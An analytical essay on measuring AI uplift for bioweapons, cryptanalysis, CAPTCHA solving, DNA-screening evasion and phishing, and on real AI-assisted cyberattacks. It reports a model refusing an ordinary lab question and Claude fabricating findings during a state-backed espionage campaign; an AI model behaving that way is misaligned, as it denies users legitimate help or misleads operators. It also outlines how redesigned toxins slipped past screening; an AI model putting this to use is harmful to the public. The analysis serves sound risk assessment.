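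Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the trials behind this concern. Participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected Claude 4 model scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. RAND's null result came from the same kind of test, with models about two years older.

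Anthropic had much less evidence from the laboratory. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, it saw no sign of uplift. But everyone, including the participants without Claude, did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks. If people can already do a task, a model has little room to help them, so the pilot was weak evidence that Claude was harmless. It was better evidence that lack of skill might be a lower barrier than many had assumed, though eight people are too few to settle that.

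### The Active Site trial

Anthropic then helped to pay for a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site ran it with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training was in safety and, before being randomly assigned to groups, in how to use language models. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

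The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together represent the main stages of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the models made no measurable difference to this outcome.

Five of the novices working without AI, about one in fifteen, completed the sequence in eight weeks with no teacher, so lack of skill had never been an absolute barrier. However, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested each task separately. The trial therefore did not test whether a novice could obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or carry a project through from start to finish.

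Experts misjudged the barrier in both directions. When planning the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the full sequence. Specialists and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The full sequence was harder than any of them expected. But one part, growing cells, was easier than expected, and 55% of the internet group managed it.

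### How a trial can miss a doubling

With so few successes, the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. If the models had doubled the success rate, the AI group would most likely have had about ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which for rare events is almost the same as a doubling of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

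The rarer the success, the larger the trial has to be. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 70 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,000 |

A real attack by a novice would presumably succeed far less than 1% of the time. No trial could directly measure a doubling of that rate, even though a government would care a great deal about it. Researchers therefore have to choose tasks that more people can complete, and argue that help with those tasks would carry over to an attack.

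### Whole tasks and single steps

Counting partial progress is one way around the problem. Active Site split four of its tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, on average about six days sooner than the internet group. The difference in success rates between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among those who attended nearly every session.

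The group with AI led at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so one early advantage can show up repeatedly. The lead is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, in which case chance alone would produce a lead at least that large only about once in 180,000 trials. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, though this analysis by Hong and colleagues was exploratory and not the trial's main test.

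Small gains at each step could greatly increase the share of novices who finish. If novices pass each of ten steps 80% of the time, 11% of them finish. If they pass each step 85% of the time, 20% finish, nearly twice as many, although a trial of this size would struggle to detect a difference of five percentage points at any one step. This calculation assumes that the people who pass the early steps because of AI are as good at the later ones as everyone else. If most of them would fail at the last step, the early gains would lead to few if any extra successes. The Active Site results are compatible with both possibilities.

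Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the range includes both a reduction in success and more than a doubling.

### Why gains on paper were larger

Trials using computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult written and programming problems. Those with language models were 4.2 times as accurate as those without. Experts had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with language models outscored them on three. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The trial was also small, with one group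 of 10 people and another of 47.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found something similar. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure. This is smaller than a 4.7-fold rise in the success rate. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, for example, about 54% would succeed with it. The best models also scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong.

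Hands-on skill could explain why such large gains on paper shrank in the laboratory. Participants in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But they may also have used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using the same models. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. Even where heavier use is linked to success, the heavier users may simply be more persistent.

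A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original data suggested that 56 members of the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. This seemed to confirm that the hard part was the manual work.

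The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, and about half of the people who started the task failed before hand skills could matter.

Some of the 29 may have chosen correctly because they were more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. If they had done as well, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be a large increase from correcting mistakes that, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, models from 2026 no longer make. They also found that the newer models are better at handling badly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask.

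### What a trial of last year's model can show

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* was reporting how GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at everyday laboratory science. A researcher who had worked on the trial wrote, in reflections published by METR (2026), that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

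A null result therefore goes out of date quickly. Evidence that 2025 models did not help much applies to 2026 models only if better models cannot remove the obstacle. The reanalysis suggests that part of the obstacle was wrong advice, which better models can avoid giving. A positive result lasts longer because a newer model is unlikely to be less helpful unless its developer has added safeguards.

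The internet-only group's results do not depend on any model, so they will remain useful for as long as laboratory equipment and online teaching material stay roughly as they were in 2025. Anyone who wants to rely on lack of skill as a barrier can start from these results. A future trial could use them to choose tasks on which success is neither too rare nor too common to show a difference between groups.

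### Two burdens of proof

Given this evidence, developers and governments must choose whether to restrict a model only after someone shows that it gives real uplift, or to restrict it until someone shows that it does not.

The best argument for waiting is that no trial can rule out uplift completely, because any trial can miss a small enough effect. Requiring certainty would therefore mean never lifting a restriction, and it could also have justified restricting search engines. Restrictions, meanwhile, have immediate drawbacks. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist gave two of them 85%. This example covers only one question and one grader, but it shows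 how a safeguard can obstruct a legitimate user who can get the answer elsewhere.

Acting early makes sense because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen. Anthropic said it might lift its restrictions on Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Waiting for proof from a laboratory means waiting for a trial that takes most of a year and may well miss the effect. By the time the results come out, millions of people may be using a stronger model.

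The Active Site result should change a decision only a little. If someone initially thought it equally likely that the models doubled novices' odds of success and that they made no difference, learning only that the trial found no significant effect should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual results, in which the AI group did slightly worse, would lower it to about 30%. The gains on individual steps would raise it again somewhat.

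Whether a 30% probability justifies restricting a model depends on what the restriction would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction costs $50 million a year in delayed research, and that a doubling would cause an expected $5 billion a year in harm. If the restriction prevented all of that harm, it would be justified whenever the probability of a doubling exceeded 1%. If most attackers could switch to an unrestricted model, and the restriction prevented only a fiftieth of the harm, the probability would have to exceed 50%. People who agree about the trials can therefore still disagree about what to do, and how easily attackers can find a substitute may matter more than a more precise estimate of uplift.

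Under either burden of proof, evaluators also need to decide how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues think their pooled estimate probably rules out an average increase of more than 2.6 times. That could be evidence of safety, at least for the models of mid-2025, to someone who would tolerate a tripling, but not to someone who would not tolerate a doubling. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and none of the later trials has established this.

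## Direct tests of single controls: encryption keys, CAPTCHAs, DNA screening and login keys

Some technical controls are easier to test than novices' lack of skill, because researchers can attack the control itself and see whether it fails. They have done this with encryption keys, CAPTCHAs, DNA order screening and login keys. Institutions had relied on all four as adequate, but attackers were gaining abilities that seemed to threaten them: respectively, cheaper computing, machine vision, protein design and persuasive writing.

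### The 56-bit key

In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now called NIST, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect unclassified government data. Banks adopted it too, and it became the most widely used cipher in the world. DES scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 bits, each 0 or 1, which allows 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Someone who has a scrambled message and knows part of the original can try keys one by one until the unscrambled text matches that part. DES can't be harder to break than this search, however well the rest of the cipher is designed.

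Critics argued that DES's 56-bit key was too short. NIST's short history of the cipher, *Data Encryption Standard*, says NBS replied that DES would withstand any practical attack for its expected life of 15 years, and promised a review every five years. NBS thus put an expiry date on its claim that the cipher was sufficient, which the official texts of 2026 do not do for their claims. But it did not say how much money it assumed an attacker would have.

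The leading critics were Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalled first estimating that a machine that could find a key in a week would cost $650 million. His and Hellman's finished design cut the price to $20 million and the time to a day. It used a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, so the machine would test a trillion keys a second and get through all 72 quadrillion in 20 hours.

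In August 1976 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) invited engineers from industry to a workshop to check such estimates. Its *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) includes a million-chip machine much like Diffie's, with the same search time. The engineers priced it at $72 million, thought nobody could have it running before 1990, and gave it a 10–20% chance of success. The two sides' cost estimates therefore differed by less than a factor of four. They disagreed mainly about the date, and even the engineers' date fell within the 15 years that NBS expected to use DES.

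Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Chip makers at the workshop objected that DES was already about as complicated as a single chip could hold, and that a longer key might delay the standard by a year or two. The drawback was real but temporary, and NBS kept the key at 56 bits.

Paper estimates of what it would take to find a DES key continued to fall. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research designed a machine that would cost under $1 million and find a key every three hours. But nobody had publicly built one, and according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, American officials still maintained that reading a single message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. RSA, a security company, offered prizes to anyone who could find a DES key.

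| Date | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Volunteers' computers across the internet | 5 months |
| Early 1998 | Volunteers' computers across the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | EFF's purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

Luck affects these times, because a search ends as soon as it reaches the right key. The 1997 volunteers tried only a quarter of the keys, while their successors tried 85%. EFF's machine was also lucky, finishing after about a quarter. At 88 billion keys a second, it would have needed nine and a half days to try them all.

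The July 1998 result settled the argument over whether DES was adequate. Diffie pointed out that a network of volunteers can win a contest but is useless to a spy, who has to work in secret. EFF's machine could be used in secret, and EFF, a small non-profit, had built it in under a year for less than $250,000. DES was still adequate only if no government or criminal gang could do the same.

Anyone could have roughly predicted what EFF paid in 1998 from figures the sponsors' own engineers supplied in 1976. If the workshop's $72 million for 1990 halves every 18 months, a standard rule for falling computer prices, and the search may take as long as EFF's did, the cost in 1998 comes to about $160,000.

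NIST moved users to Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys and has an effective key length of 112 or 168 bits. In 2001 it approved a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of up to 256 bits. But it did not withdraw DES until 2005, seven years after EFF's demonstration (NIST, 2005). Diffie had expected people to keep using DES because they had invested so much in equipment for it. A new cipher also could not protect old messages, because anyone who had recorded a DES message in 1985 could read it once machines that could break DES became cheap.

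NBS's original claim was reasonable. For most users, DES was probably adequate until about 1992, when the 15 years ended. The bigger mistake was to keep relying on DES after that, through several reviews that were supposed to catch this problem.

### What a bit is worth in years

Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, combined this with the rule of thumb that a given sum buys twice as much computing power every 18 months. One more bit therefore cancels 18 months of progress:

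years gained = 1.5 × bits added

| Key length | Length of search compared with DES | Years gained over DES |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 1 | 0 |
| 66 bits | 1,024 times | 15 |
| 90 bits | 17 billion times | 51 |
| 112 bits | 72 quadrillion times | 84 |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10²¹ times | 108 |

Ten more bits would have kept DES as hard to search in 1992 as it was in 1977. If computing power kept doubling at the same rate, which it may not, a machine costing as much as EFF's could break a 128-bit key in about 2106.

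Blaze and colleagues noted that a defender usually needs little more computing to encrypt with a 128-bit key than with a 40-bit key. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for 1996, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for another 20 years.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, Lenstra and Verheul (1999) assumed that 56 bits had been adequate until 1982, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years while computers also get cheaper. This gives 83 bits for 2016, seven fewer than Blaze and colleagues recommended for about the same date, and 90 bits for 2026. Two careful methods can therefore differ by seven bits, or about a decade of progress. Longer keys require so little extra computation that a buyer can choose 128 bits and ignore the disagreement.

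### Shortcuts found by AI

All this arithmetic holds only if an attacker has no better method than trying every key. Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption", because nobody can inspect a cipher and tell whether a shortcut exists. But researchers attacked the design of DES for a quarter of a century without finding a practical shortcut, which is why NIST could build Triple DES out of it.

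Finding shortcuts takes mathematical skill, which AI models have been gaining quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a loss of 26 bits, which is equivalent to 39 years of hardware progress. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000. A safety margin stated in years is therefore reliable only if attacks improve gradually.

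Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers could restore its strength by doubling the size of its keys. But HAWK's main advantage over its rivals was its efficiency, and the larger keys would remove much of that advantage.

Mythos Preview made less progress against AES. It made the best known attack on a weakened version, which has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10, 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody could carry out even the faster attack, because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and the full cipher is unaffected. At first the model treated any improvement as impossible and did not attempt the task, so the researcher had to prompt it several times to look for new ideas. If Anthropic had stopped after the early runs, it would have had a null result because the model had not tried.

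The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why ciphers such as AES should hold up better than public-key schemes such as HAWK. Public-key schemes, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden way to reverse the calculation. An attacker may find another way to exploit that structure. The designers of AES didn't need such a structure, so they could make the scrambling as messy as they liked.

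Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, agreed and went further, predicting that language models will not break any established scheme. The argument from structure is persuasive. Aumasson also argued that people have explored the known methods of attack so thoroughly that models are unlikely to find entirely new ones. This second argument is weaker because it infers what models will find from what people have found, and HAWK had also survived two rounds of expert review.

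In a result from 30 November 2026, an internal version of Claude found a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards meant to resist such computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported an expert panel's estimate that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which makes it useless in practice. The panel still expected researchers to improve the attack. It advised organisations to use the highest security level their systems support and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat both. Many organisations already combine schemes. About 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm.

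### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a visitor must solve before a website lets them open an account, post a comment or buy a ticket. Designers pick a task that is easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photographs that contain a bus. The puzzle works only while people are better at the task than software.

Researchers have measured that gap for more than twenty years. In 2003 Mori and Malik wrote a program that read 92% of the distorted words in a CAPTCHA that Yahoo used. By 2014 Google reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest distorted text. Websites switched to picture puzzles, above all Google's reCAPTCHA v2. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists several later attacks, and *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests eight AI models on ten types of puzzle.

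| Year | Puzzle | Solved by software |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Distorted words, Yahoo | 92% |
| 2014 | Hardest distorted text | 99.8% |
| 2016 | reCAPTCHA v2 pictures | 71% |
| 2020 | reCAPTCHA v2 pictures | 83% |
| 2025 | 26 types, general-purpose model | 61% |
| 2026 | Ten types, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% |

The results in the table come from different puzzles under different conditions, so they don't show a single trend. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 70.0% in the tests by Song and colleagues but 56.8% on the puzzles in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026). The 85.4% for Salman and Bicakci's own system is its accuracy in recognising images, not the share of complete puzzles it passed.

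People also fail some CAPTCHAs. On the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), they succeeded 93.3% of the time, and every AI agent did far worse. On distorted text, Searles and colleagues found in 2023 that people were right only 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the version, which made them less accurate than software. Making distorted text harder at that point would have blocked more of a website's customers than bots.

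CAPTCHAs differ from encryption mainly in that a harder puzzle is harder for everybody, whereas adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the key's owner. When machines are better than people at a task, no level of difficulty blocks machines without also blocking people.

Models still often fail some types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 55.5% of puzzles that required clicking icons in the right order. All the models Song and colleagues tested did worse on cluttered pages, and worse again when the site also checked how they moved and clicked. But an attacker with a 55.5% success rate per attempt would still have a 91% chance of getting through at least once in three independent attempts.

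Tests of general-purpose models also understate what a determined attacker could do. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, special training raised an openly available model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%. Changing the images may not help for long. Salman and Bicakci found that small alterations could reduce the accuracy of one part of their system from 83% to 0%, but automatic retraining brought it back to 65%. When they simulated a website that changed its alterations every month for a year, the system recovered each time.

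Websites still use CAPTCHAs, and reCAPTCHA v2 is still common. One reason is that a puzzle software can solve may still deter abuse by adding a small cost to each attempt. The general-purpose system that solved 61% of puzzles in 2025 cost $2.40 for every 100 solutions, so solving one for each of 10,000 fake accounts would cost $240. That may deter someone who hopes to earn a cent from each account, but not someone reselling concert tickets.

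Many sites now rely less on the puzzle and more on signs of automation, such as traces that certain software leaves in the browser or unnatural pointer movements. reCAPTCHA v3 assesses visitors by their behaviour without showing them a puzzle. These checks may work better for a while, but they too depend on machines being bad at something, in this case imitating people. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to give a website cryptographic evidence that a request comes from a genuine device. An attacker then has to buy devices, which better machine vision does not make cheaper, although the evidence does not show that a person is present.

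### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous genes and proteins, and staff review suspicious matches. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls synthesis a choke point because few laboratories make long stretches of DNA themselves. The software works well only if a dangerous order resembles a gene or protein already known to be dangerous.

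AI tools for protein design have weakened that assumption. They can propose a sequence that differs from the original but is meant to do the same job. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker tested whether such sequences would get past screening. They used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

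Wittmann and colleagues then ran a much larger test with the makers of screening software. They generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online. Thousands of variants went undetected. Some tools missed more than others, and the researchers concluded that the tools could not reliably detect redesigned sequences.

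The software makers updated their tools before the results came out in October 2025. The updated tools flagged on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers considered most likely to work. This is a sensible group to concentrate on, because variants that look less likely to work are also less dangerous. But those likelihoods were computer predictions, and nobody made the dangerous proteins in a laboratory, so the roughly 3% that the tools missed might include many working toxins or none.

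The repair was quick partly because a handful of suppliers could change their software and protect every company that used it, whereas replacing DES meant replacing equipment in banks all over the world. Screening also has an advantage over CAPTCHAs, because a customer whose order raises an alarm has already given the company a name, an address and a means of payment, while a program that fails a puzzle can try again at once.

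The test covered only the software, not how well companies check their customers, how staff handle an alarm, or how much DNA comes from companies that do not screen. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine can also avoid screening by DNA companies. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, one of the paper's authors, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 American executive order encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers for this reason.

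The update does not solve the harder problem of screening newly invented proteins, since all 75,000 variants started from proteins already on a list. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre saw a significant future challenge in predicting which new proteins might be dangerous. Software would have to predict what a protein does, because looking for resemblance to known threats would not be enough. The same advances that help designers may make such predictions possible. Whether screening stays adequate will depend on whether screeners use those advances before people designing dangerous proteins do, and on how often someone repeats the test.

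### Login keys and persuasive messages

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends a message to persuade someone to open a fake website and type in a password. For years, a common defence was to teach people to notice clumsy wording and implausible stories. Language models write fluently and can research a target and tailor the message.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues measured the effect in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link.

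| Who wrote the email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

The trial shows that a tailored message written by AI is far more effective than an ordinary one. Each group had about 25 people, so the true click rate for AI could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 72%, which is too wide a range to show that AI is exactly as good as experts. In a similar experiment a year earlier, emails written by GPT-4 got 30% to 44% of people to click, compared with 69% to 79% for emails written by experts.

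After a victim clicks the link, the criminal still needs them to type in a password that works. Many organisations also require a one-time code, sent by text message or generated on a phone, but a fake site can collect that code too and use it within seconds.

A login key leaves a phishing victim with no password or code to give away. It is a small device, or a passkey stored on a phone or computer, that creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each website. When the owner logs in, the site sends a random challenge. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to, and the device signs the result with a private key that never leaves it. On a fake site, the address doesn't match and the device has no key to use, so the login fails even if the owner believes the site is genuine. In 2022 CISA described FIDO, the standard behind these keys, as the only widely available login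 method that resists phishing.

The best field evidence comes from companies that use them. Google began requiring all its staff to use physical keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that, since then, nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees. In 2019 it published figures for its customers, based on research with two American universities:

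| Extra protection on the account | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

As with Cyber Essentials, some of the effect may come from careful users. Targeted attacks used to be rare because someone had to research each victim. If AI made every phishing attack as good as a targeted one, then based on the table, the share that gets past a text-message code would rise from 4% to 24%, while the share that gets past a key would stay at zero.

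An attack on Cloudflare in July 2022 comes closer to a direct test, because it did deceive some employees. At least 76 received text messages linking to a convincing copy of the company's login page, and three entered their passwords. The fake page sent the passwords to the attackers immediately and asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare's staff used login keys instead of codes, so the attackers could not get in. Twilio, another technology company, suffered a very similar attack at about the same time, and the intruders reached customer data.

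All this happened before current AI models existed, but that matters less here than it does for most old evidence. Attackers with current models would have persuaded more than three people at Cloudflare, but the outcome did not depend on how many people believed the message.

Attackers still have several ways to get around a login key, and AI can help with some of them. Many services let a user who has lost the key log in by a weaker method, such as a text message, and an attacker can choose that method too. A caller with a plausible story may persuade a help desk to register a new device. If a firm issues keys but leaves these fallbacks in place, attackers can target them instead of the login page. Malicious software on the victim's computer can take over a session after a genuine login. Attackers can also persuade an employee to approve access for a harmful app or to send money, which a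 login key doesn't prevent.

The login key also relies on a digital signature, usually based on elliptic curves. A mathematical shortcut for breaking that signature scheme would defeat the key however well the rest of the system worked. AI's progress in mathematics may therefore matter more for login keys than its progress in writing.

### Why some controls held

One way to test a control is to imagine an attacker with an unlimited amount of whichever ability is growing. Even if every phishing message persuaded its reader, a login key would not sign a request from a fake site. If software could see as well as any person and imitate a person's movements perfectly, a CAPTCHA would only add a small expense to each attempt. Unlimited computing power would break any encryption key in principle, but computing power grows at a rate that people can estimate, so a defender can add enough bits to stay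 ahead for a century. Screening for DNA that resembles known threats would eventually fail against a perfect designer, unless the screeners also learned to predict what a protein does.

Whether a control lasts also depends on how hard it is for defenders to strengthen it and for attackers to catch up. Lengthening an encryption key from 56 to 66 bits multiplies an attacker's work by about a thousand, and the user barely notices. Updating four DNA screening tools took their makers some work, and a better design program may force them to do it again. Making a CAPTCHA harder drives away some of a website's customers, and software may learn to solve the new version within months.

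DES shows that a cheap way to strengthen a control does not help if nobody uses it. Diffie and Hellman had proposed longer keys before the standard took effect, and the objection that these would not fit on one chip was out of date within a few years. Longer keys had become cheaper by then, but switching to them had become more expensive because banks had already bought DES equipment.

These are only four cases, and it is easy in hindsight to say which ability attackers had to lack for each control to work. In 1976 the sponsors of DES could reasonably have thought that its strength lay in the cipher's design, which was largely sound. The explanation is therefore not a basis for estimating the probability that another control will hold. It is more useful for deciding what to test, because a control that depends on attackers being bad at something needs retesting whenever they get better at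 it.

Some basic measures against hacking resemble a login key. Removing an unused program, for example, closes a route into the network whether the attacker is a novice or GPT-6.2 Astra. Other measures are closer to a CAPTCHA. Complicated network settings, like those of Zero Energy, protect a firm only until someone finds the mistake in them. Training staff to notice badly written emails depends on criminals writing badly, which they no longer have to do.

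## Reports of real attacks and official forecasts

Kate, the NCSC technical director, defended the basics on the grounds that AI had made attackers faster but not materially more sophisticated. Since early 2024, AI developers and security agencies have published accounts of real attacks. Readers can use these to check how accurate her description is and whether, if accurate, it would support a claim that existing defences suffice.

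### What attackers have done with AI

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that OpenAI had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models to translate documents, look up public information, correct code and draft phishing messages. The companies had seen no particularly novel attacks. In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model. Google concluded that AI was making them more productive but had not yet given them new capabilities.

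Google changed its description in November 2025, when it reported malicious programs that query a language model while they run. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a subcommittee of the US Congress, mentions one that used general-purpose models to write harmful functions on demand. Such a program can use different code each time it runs, so antivirus software that looks for known code is less likely to detect it.

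In the same month, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

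This campaign fits the finding that attackers are using AI without new techniques. But a few people directed attacks on 30 organisations with tools that anyone can download, so the lack of new techniques does not rule out large campaigns by small groups.

News of the first known zero-day built with AI followed on 11 May 2026 (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). A criminal group had a script that exploited an unreported flaw in a web-based administration tool to bypass its two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. According to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, Google's researchers suspected AI because the script was full of tutorial-style comments and included a made-up severity score. They thought the model was unlikely to be Claude Mythos.

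That script challenges basic controls more directly than anything in the earlier reports. Users of the tool had no patch to install, and the exploit was designed to avoid the second login check. Keeping the tool off the public internet might still have protected them. The way Google identified the script also suggests that other cases have gone unnoticed, since an attacker can remove much of the evidence by deleting the comments.

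Google's language has become stronger since then. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a member of its threat intelligence team described a move from simple experimentation to "industrial scale" use. Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled its 8 September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) "From Prompting to Autonomy". In the next issue, on 16 November, the group announced that activity by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

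Google has a commercial interest in this message. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), posted the same day, said that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks and promoted Google's own AI product for stopping them. But Google was already selling security products in January 2025, when it reported no new capabilities, so the change in its language is probably not just marketing.

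One of these reports counts hacking groups, another counts countries and another counts targets, so comparing their counts can't show how fast AI-assisted attacks are growing. Kate's description fits the reports up to early 2025 well, but fits the later ones less well.

Part of the difficulty is that "technique" can be defined too broadly. Criminals and spies were exploiting zero-days long before language models existed, so a gang that uses AI to develop its first zero-day exploit is using an old technique, even though the gang's ability and the danger to its victims are new. If analysts define techniques this broadly, "no new techniques" can stay true however capable attackers become.

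### How intruders got in

The NCSC's 2026 annual review covers the year to 31 August. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws in internet-connected systems, stolen login details, or deceiving people. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service.

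These figures are a good argument for basic defences. Prompt updates would have closed many of the known flaws. Login keys like the ones that protected Cloudflare would have stopped much of the phishing and made most stolen passwords useless on their own. Martin reports from the same review that even attackers linked to hostile states often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

But the four categories describe where an attack began, not how much skill it took. An analyst would record an attack on a public-facing application both when an AI agent broke into a company's website through a zero-day it had discovered and when an attacker used a flaw the company had left unpatched for two years. The 88% figure could therefore stay the same while attacks became much harder to prevent.

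Prompt patching also does not stop every attack that uses a known flaw. According to CPO Magazine, three flaws in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft accounted for 29 of the incidents in the NCSC's previous review. Attackers had begun exploiting all three before the makers released patches, so even a firm that installed every update on the day it came out could have been an early victim.

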